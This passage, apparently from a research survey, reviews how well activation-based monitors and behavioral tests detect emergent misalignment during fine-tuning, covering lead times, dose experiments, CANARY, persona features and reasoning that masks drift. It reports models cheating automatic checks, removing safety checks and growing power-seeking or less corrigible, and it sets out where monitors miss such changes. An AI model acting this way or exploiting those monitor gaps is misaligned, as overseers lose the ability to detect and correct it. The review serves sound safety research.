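Nghiem and colleagues measured lead times for their trait-space monitor, which predicts a checkpoint's misalignment rate from seven probe scores. In 24 of the 36 main test runs, both the predicted and the measured rate passed 6 percent at some point. The predicted rate passed it first in 4 of these runs, at the same checkpoint as the measured rate in 16, and later in 4. The lead time, which is the number of steps by which the predicted rate passed 6 percent before the measured rate did, had a median of zero and a mean of 0.4.

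One can work out from the error counts which runs these were:

| Runs (three seeds each) | When the alarm came |
|---|---|
| Llama, risky financial advice | 10 steps early in all three |
| Qwen, risky financial advice | 20 steps early, at the same checkpoint, and 10 steps late |
| Gemma, subtle misinformation | 10 steps late in all three |
| The other five combinations | At the same checkpoint in all 15 |

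All three seeds agreed for Llama and for Gemma, so the timing seems to depend more on the model and dataset than on chance. The monitor probably predicted a rate slightly too high for Llama and too low for Gemma. The early alarms cover five checkpoints, which are the five false alarms in the monitor's main results. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe set off an alarm.

Because checkpoints were 10 steps apart, the measured lead time could only be a multiple of 10 steps. In the 16 runs where both crossings fell at the same checkpoint, either could have come first by up to 9 steps. The scores leveled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, and 382 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous. Finding out which crossing came first under full fine-tuning would require a checkpoint every step or two.

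The 6 percent threshold is applied to only 72 answers per checkpoint. If the answers are independent and all gradable, a checkpoint with a true rate of 5 percent has a 29 percent chance of counting as dangerous, and one with a true rate of 8 percent has a 31 percent chance of counting as safe. The measured date of the behavioral change could therefore easily be off by one checkpoint, and most of the nonzero lead times are no longer than that.

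The monitor's design also makes a lead time of zero the expected result. Its predictor was trained to estimate the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, and the alarm uses the same 6 percent threshold as the behavioral measure, so a perfect predictor would have a lead time of zero in every run. An early alarm means the predictor has overestimated the current rate. One could look for a real lead by training the predictor to estimate the misalignment rate 20 or 30 steps ahead. Lowering only the alarm threshold, say to 3 percent, would also give earlier alarms, but it would cause more false alarms in runs that level off below 6 percent.

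The lead times therefore support Nghiem and colleagues' conclusion that the monitor is mainly a way to choose checkpoints for behavioral testing that takes little compute. They don't rule out that the activations contain earlier signs of misalignment. An ordinary two-sample test on the same activations would probably have detected a change long before any misalignment appeared, but it would probably have done so in the harmless runs too.

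### Sudden transitions during fine-tuning

If an abrupt internal change reliably came just before a sudden onset of misalignment, an operator could watch for that change. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported a sharp transition of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned models with a rank-1 adapter, a form of LoRA in which the update to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, so one can track the direction of the learned change from step to step.

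*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B, trained alternately on risky and safe financial advice. With $v_t$ as the adapter vector at step $t$, they computed the cosine between $v_{t+5} - v_t$ and $v_{t-5} - v_t$. The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not line up with the misalignment rate and did not recur in later phases. The cosine rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

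This is evidence against a reliable internal signal, but it has limitations. Rao and colleagues tracked the adapter's weights, not activations. They measured behavior only every 25 steps, and they compared the spike in the rank-1 adapter with the misalignment rate of a model trained with a larger adapter. They also had to correct their initial finding that safe advice seemed to realign the model almost immediately and make it resistant to further misalignment. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and with answers of similar length, the model could become misaligned again.

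Other work suggests that misalignment appears after other changes. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behavior changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the training data push on the weights. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that, in the same work, alignment accounted for only about 3 percent of the total change in behavior and worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If that order is typical, a two-sample test on the model's answers could detect drift before a misalignment score does, without access to activations.

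In Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments, misalignment also appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a twin trained on secure code. Seven combinations of model and random seed became significantly more misaligned than their twins. At the last checkpoint before the difference became significant, these seven had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task, with a range of 75 to 100 percent. In DeepSeek-V3.1, this checkpoint was step 8 of 40. Misalignment may have begun somewhat earlier, since a small difference can fail to reach significance.

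A model that has learned most of a new task must have changed internally, so internal drift almost certainly came before measurable misalignment in these runs. But the twins trained on secure code also learned a task, so a general drift test would have flagged them too. A more specific signal might work better. Schreiber and Goldstein mention that Fierro and Roger detected emergent misalignment during training by comparing the weight update with a known misalignment direction, though so far only in models with 7 billion parameters.

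Misalignment may develop gradually. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and found that misalignment mostly rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. When the rise is this smooth, the point at which behavior counts as changed depends on the chosen threshold, and so does any lead time between internal drift and behavioral change.

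### Forecasts from the first training step

The earliest possible forecast would come before training has changed any weights. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried this with Qwen2.5-14B. For each test question, the margin $M$ is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient, so its direction is $u = -\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$, where $L$ is the training loss. The reading

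$$R = \langle \nabla M,\, u \rangle$$

is then the rate at which the margin starts to change as the weights move along $u$.

Across questions, the readings correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margins had moved as many as 375 steps later. But the readings mostly predict which questions have margins that move easily, and the margins also rose on average when the training data presented the same insecure code as teaching material. The readings for the two datasets correlated at 0.99 across questions and differed by only about 7 percent of their common level. After adjusting for gradient size, ordinary chat data gave a higher reading than insecure code, so a high reading does not indicate danger.

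Nadaf found a small internal difference in the expected direction at the first step, but no matching difference in behavior followed. After training, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned in the models trained on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent in those trained on the teaching version.

Zhang and colleagues similarly used a model's activations on test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how harmless its answers to each question would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variance between questions. An operator could use such a forecast to decide which questions to check first, but it can't distinguish a harmful fine-tuning run from a harmless one, because the activations before fine-tuning are the same whatever the training data.

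## Whether internal tests detect what behavioral tests miss

Early warning can also mean using a finished model's activations to detect a harmful change that its answers don't show. Lead times within a training run can't show whether this is possible, because training on lightly contaminated data may never visibly change the model's answers.

Researchers study this question with *dose experiments*, in which they fine-tune copies of one model on datasets of equal size with increasing shares of harmful examples. Kaplan, for instance, used 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and replaced a larger share of the correct answers with harmful ones at each dose. The questions and training settings are the same at every dose, so the model trained on 0 percent harmful answers is a matched benign control. If an internal measure differs from that control at a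 lower dose than the model's answers do, the internal test has detected a change that the behavioral test missed.

The value of such a result depends on the strength of the behavioral test, because any internal measure looks sensitive next to a weak one. The internal measure also has to distinguish the contaminated model from a harmlessly fine-tuned control, not just from the original model.

### CANARY at a dose of 1 percent

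Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, reports the lowest dose at which an internal test has worked. Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into benign medical advice at shares from 1 to 20 percent, fine-tuned small models on the mixtures, and scored each model as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10 to 30 unlabeled prompts and subtract their activations at the last token of a middle layer.
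2. Pass the difference through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model.
3. Set to zero the features that seem to reflect style, which are those that weaken most when one exaggerates the difference between the two models.
4. Turn the remaining features back into a vector, take its squared length, and average over the prompts.
5. Compare the scores with those of models fine-tuned on benign data only.

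On the main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the internal test had an AUC of 1.000 at every dose, with a 95 percent interval of 0.997 to 1.000 at the lowest dose. Generated text gave no signal at doses below 7.5 percent. Mixing in harmless text in a legal persona, or random tokens, gave an AUC of about 0.5, so unfamiliar data alone did not raise the score. The internal half of this experiment is well designed because it has a matched control and two further harmless comparisons.

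The separation between contaminated and clean models barely grew with the dose, though. Their scores were 3.28 standard deviations apart at 1 percent contamination and 3.67 apart at 20 percent. Parekh's formula for the lowest detectable dose assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share, so twenty times the dose should give about twenty times the separation, unless the scores also become much more variable. The effect might saturate almost immediately, or the scores might reflect some difference between the clean and contaminated runs other than the harmful share.

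The result is also weaker in some settings. At 5 percent contamination, the AUC was about 0.82 for the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. When Parekh trained the main model with a small LoRA adapter, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.86 at doses from 2 to 15 percent. This is a serious limitation because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune. Parekh argues that small adapters also limit how much harm an attacker can implant, but Kaplan produced clear misalignment with larger LoRA adapters, and Nghiem and colleagues also produced it with LoRA.

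### Sampled text and output probabilities

The behavioral half of the experiment was much weaker. Parekh judged the output on 30 prompts and counted a signal if more than 5 percent of the answers, meaning at least two, were harmful. A model that gives harmful answers 5 percent of the time would produce fewer than two in 55 percent of such tests. Even if all 30 answers were harmless, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 9.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

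In another of Parekh's experiments, the main model had a harm rate of 70 percent after fine-tuning with 5 percent contamination, and suppressing 16 autoencoder features reduced it to 10 percent. The prompts or sampling settings probably differed from those in the 30-prompt test, but a model with contamination below the 7.5 percent threshold could evidently still produce a lot of harmful text.

The 30-prompt test did use an aid to detection, which comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). The method samples from exaggerated scores for each next token,

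$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}),$$

where $z_{\text{before}}$ and $z_{\text{after}}$ are the raw scores from the original and the fine-tuned model. Goodfire applied it to Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning with 5 percent bad medical advice. When the prompt was an unrelated complaint about a husband, about 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. With $\alpha = 0.3$ it was 1 in 30.

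The outputs of that model therefore contained a signal at 5 percent contamination. Finding at least one harmful answer with 95 percent probability would take about 30,000 ordinary samples or about 90 amplified ones. With 30 amplified samples, the chance of getting at least two harmful answers is only 26 percent, so a test like Parekh's would usually have missed the signal. Amplification also exaggerates harmless changes, so a careful auditor would amplify a benign fine-tune for comparison. Goodfire recommends amplification for finding unwanted behavior but warns that it overstates how common the behavior is.

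Amplification works because fine-tuning can change the probabilities of many tokens without making any of the harmful ones likely enough to turn up in a small sample. Part of the gap that Parekh found may therefore come from sampling text instead of measuring output probabilities, and have little to do with activations. One of Parekh's comparisons, which used differences between the two models to flag individual prompts as harmful, supports this. The KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities had an AUC of 0.96, the same as CANARY, while the raw length of the activation difference had 0.88. However, flagging prompts is a different task from flagging models, and Parekh did not try the KL divergence on whole models at 1 percent contamination, which would show how much the activations add.

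*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources of information more directly. Its method runs both models on ordinary web text, records which tokens' raw scores fine-tuning raised the most at each position, and lists the tokens that come up most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in texts on other subjects. The paper compared this list with one derived from average activation differences, using fine-tuning data that ranged from undiluted to one part in three. At every dilution, the list from output scores contained more relevant tokens and was more helpful to an AI agent guessing what the fine-tuning had been about.

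This means that comparing activations with a few sampled answers can't establish that only the activations contain the evidence. Output probabilities may still contain less information than activations, because a better method for reading the activations might have performed better. The result also provides little evidence about contamination as low as 1 percent.

### A persona feature at low doses

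Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a similar gap in a much larger model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. One of these, which they named the toxic persona feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made misaligned versions behave better, so the feature seems to play a causal role.

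Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of incorrect answers. When only 5 percent of the examples were incorrect, activation of the toxic persona feature rose substantially for both health advice and code, but the misalignment score was still 0 percent. The score first rose above zero at 25 percent incorrect examples for health advice and 75 percent for code.

That score comes from a narrow test of 44 prompts, which counts an answer as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Wanting more power, for instance, doesn't count by itself. When Wang and colleagues ran a broader set of behavioral tests on the models trained on code, the score for insecure code rose above its baseline before the scores for broad misalignment did. A behavioral test close to the training data would therefore have narrowed the gap.

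The same problem affects a second result. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheat on automatic checks, for example by skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. This model also scored 0 percent on the main test, while the toxic persona feature was more active than in a control trained on honest answers. They suggest that this is an early warning, but the model was already more likely to claim results from tools it could not use, to remove safety checks when they got in the way of its task, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended. The feature gave a useful hint that something was wrong, but a broader set of behavioral questions would have done so too.

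An auditor would also need to know which feature to watch. Wang and colleagues chose the toxic persona feature using models that were already misaligned and prompts that brought the misalignment out. When they ranked features without those prompts, by how much each one's activation rose on the fine-tuning data, it came 58th. An auditor could find it by reading descriptions of the top hundred features, but would also have to recognize it as the important one.

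Even with a matched control, the size of a feature's shift is a poor guide to whether it contributes to misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned versions of four open models with versions fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, so that shifts caused by the subject matter would cancel. Most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most had no apparent connection to alignment and responded to things like prompt structure or particular tokens. From the rest, they picked about 30 candidates per model. Raising a candidate made an aligned model misaligned in 20 percent of cases, and features with larger shifts were no more likely to have this effect.

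### A reasoning model that passed its test

Kaplan's experiment is the most informative of the three because it measured both the answers and the activations at many doses and reported the precision of each measurement. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, though an operator can switch this off. The second, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning step.

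The main behavioral test measured whether a model would decline chances to expand its own resources, access or influence. The internal readings used Nghiem and colleagues' trait directions at one middle layer. In the table of results for Qwen, the self-interest columns give the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers relative to the model fine-tuned on correct advice alone. The last column gives the internal power-seeking reading as a percentage of its shift at the highest dose.

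| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on / off | Internal power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% / 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% / 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% / 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% / 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% / 54% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model whose training data was three-quarters harmful passed the behavioral test. The 90 percent interval for its change in self-interest stayed within 3 points of zero, or 4.3 points in a repeat with another seed. Changing servers could also move the readings by about 3 points. A second AI judge, which graded answers from 1 to 7, found no difference either. Yet the power-seeking reading had moved 71 percent of the way. Taken alone, this comparison would suggest that activations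 can show a change that is not visible in the answers.

With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often, which is also 71 percent of the full behavioral shift. Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, before the model had written anything, so it makes sense that they match the behavior in that setting. In Llama, too, both measures had made most of their full shift at 75 percent harmful data. The activations revealed a change that the behavioral test missed with reasoning on but easily found with reasoning off. An outside evaluator with no access to activations could have found it by turning reasoning off.

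A little reasoning keeps most of the drift out of the answers. In a separate run with the 75 percent model, self-interest drift fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off midway. Using repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence in place of the reasoning reduced the drift from 23 to 15 points, although this effect is less certain.

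Kaplan considers three explanations, which could all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect. Finally, reasoning makes every version of the model give more aligned answers, which leaves less room for differences at the top of the scale, but this effect is too small to explain a 30-point drop. The model also doesn't seem to have reasoned toward harmful conclusions and then hidden them, because misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in under 2 percent of replies.

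How the test handled long reasoning also affected the result. When the model used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. In other runs, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off the reasoning and forced an answer, and a drift of about 4 points was detectable at 75 percent even with reasoning on. The longest chains of reasoning seem to contain more of the drift, so discarding them probably made the model look better than it was.

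### How strong a behavioral test has to be

Kaplan's result shows how a behavioral test can fail because of a setting, but a test can also fail because it uses the wrong questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 10 to 30 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. A model trained on the mixture with 20 percent poisonous recipes appeared aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned fish or the sea. If an internal test flagged such a model, anyone who ran only the standard questions would think the test had detected a change that didn't affect behavior.

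An average over many behaviors can also hide a change in one of them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that low overall misalignment rates can conceal large shifts in particular behaviors. Kaplan saw this in a preliminary test of seven kinds of behavior. The fully harmful model's overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its score for self-interest fell by about 18.

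Behavioral tests also need large samples to detect small differences. Published misalignment rates for open models are often below 1 percent, and Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent requires about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Many studies use the same eight questions, so thousands of answers may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

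Dose experiments also rest on the assumption that a smaller amount of harmful data causes less harm. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found an exception in models with a backdoor, where a trigger in the prompt brings out the bad behavior. The misalignment rate with the trigger was highest when an intermediate share of the data was poisoned. Finding no behavioral change at two doses therefore doesn't rule out a change at a dose between them. An internal measure that rises steadily with the dose may also rank such models in the wrong order.

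A claim that internal tests detect more than behavioral tests is convincing only if the behavioral tests included questions close to the training data, covered each type of behavior separately, and were run with reasoning both on and off. The behavioral tests in Kaplan's dose experiment met all three conditions.

### Low doses in Kaplan's readings and in CANARY

Parekh's score separated models perfectly at 1 percent contamination, but most of Kaplan's readings had barely changed at 7.5 percent. The table shows how far Qwen's activations shifted from those of the model trained on correct advice, in thousandths of the typical length of the unmodified model's activations. The last column gives the distance between two models trained on the same fully harmful data with different seeds.

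| Trait | 7.5% harmful | 25% harmful | 50% harmful | 100% harmful | Between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.6 | 8.8 | 21.3 | 43.1 | 6.8 |
| Honesty | 0.1 | 12.8 | 27.9 | 65.7 | 8.2 |
| Harmlessness | 6.8 | 15.9 | 23.6 | 29.2 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 0.7 | 12.9 | 26.8 | 71.8 | 14.9 |
| Confidence | 3.7 | 7.8 | 20.3 | 58.2 | 12.9 |

At a 25 percent dose, the shifts in corrigibility and confidence are smaller than the difference between seeds, and the shift in power-seeking is only slightly larger. All five shifts exceed the seed difference at 50 percent, which is also the lowest dose at which self-interest clearly changed with reasoning off. On these traits, the activations had little or no advantage over the better behavioral test.

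Harmlessness may be an exception. At 7.5 percent harmful data, it had already made 23 percent of its full shift, and the two seeds gave nearly the same result. But Kaplan treats the harmlessness percentages as the noisiest because its full shift is the smallest, and two seeds can agree by chance. More runs at low doses would be an easy way to check.

The two studies measured different things, which could explain much of the disagreement. A trait reading is an average along one chosen direction, so it misses movements in other directions and opposite movements that cancel out. CANARY averages squared lengths, so it can detect both.

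Parekh also used prompts from the same field as the harmful data, where one would expect the largest shifts, whereas Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' general prompts. Kaplan also trained with LoRA, with which CANARY did worse. These differences make the results compatible, but they don't explain why CANARY's separation barely grew between 1 and 20 percent. Until someone applies both measures to the same models, the 1 percent figure is best read as a result about one very small model.

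### Sensitive readings that are not specific

All of Kaplan's comparisons use the correct-advice model as the control, but that model had itself moved far from the unmodified Qwen. Correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as far as harmful content shifted it beyond that point. Yet the control model did not become more self-interested. With reasoning off, its share of aligned answers on self-interest rose from 83 to 88 percent. An operator comparing it with the original would have seen a very large shift on a direction labeled power-seeking, after training only on sound medical advice. In the control runs of Nghiem and colleagues, benign answers likewise moved Llama's and Qwen's trait scores well over half as far as dangerous ones did.

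The readings are sensitive but not specific, because they respond to harmful training but also to the style and subject of the data, and probably to much else. Kaplan concludes that an internal reading can show that a model has changed, but that showing the change is harmful requires a comparison with a matched benign fine-tune.

One benign run isn't enough, either. Resampling the prompts changed Kaplan's readings by 1 to 3 percent of the full shift, whereas two seeds differed by up to about 20 percent. If 3 percent were the standard error, a 20 percent difference would be more than six standard errors, and a two-sample test over prompts would decisively reject the null hypothesis for two models trained on the same data. The independent unit for this question is the training run, and Kaplan's estimate of the variation between runs is based on only three pairs of runs.

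Subtracting the benign control also removes any harm that benign training does. After fine-tuning on correct advice, the refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the unmodified model's for Qwen with reasoning off, and 19 points lower for Llama. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance. Some of the shift that looks like a false alarm may therefore have reflected a real loss of safety. Comparison with the matched control measures the effect of the harmful data, but a company deciding whether to release the model also has to compare it with the original.

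Behavioral tests need controls for the same reason. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on two non-malicious datasets, one about unusual aesthetic preferences and one about scatological preferences. Afterward, 5.9 and 4.5 percent of the models' coherent answers to eight standard questions counted as misaligned, respectively. These rates are similar to those some studies report for deliberately harmful data. Without this baseline, a 5 percent rate after training on harmful data would look like clear evidence of that data's effect.

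### Behavioral changes that internal readings miss

Internal tests can also miss changes that behavioral tests detect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied models that refused fewer harmful requests after benign fine-tuning. It measured how strongly each layer's activations favored refusal words and compliance words. The refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal now rose earlier and ended up higher, so the models complied. Swapping activations between the original and fine-tuned models located most of the effect in the final layer.

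A probe for refusal at a middle layer could easily have indicated that the safety training was intact. A simple behavioral test is to send the model harmful requests and count the refusals.
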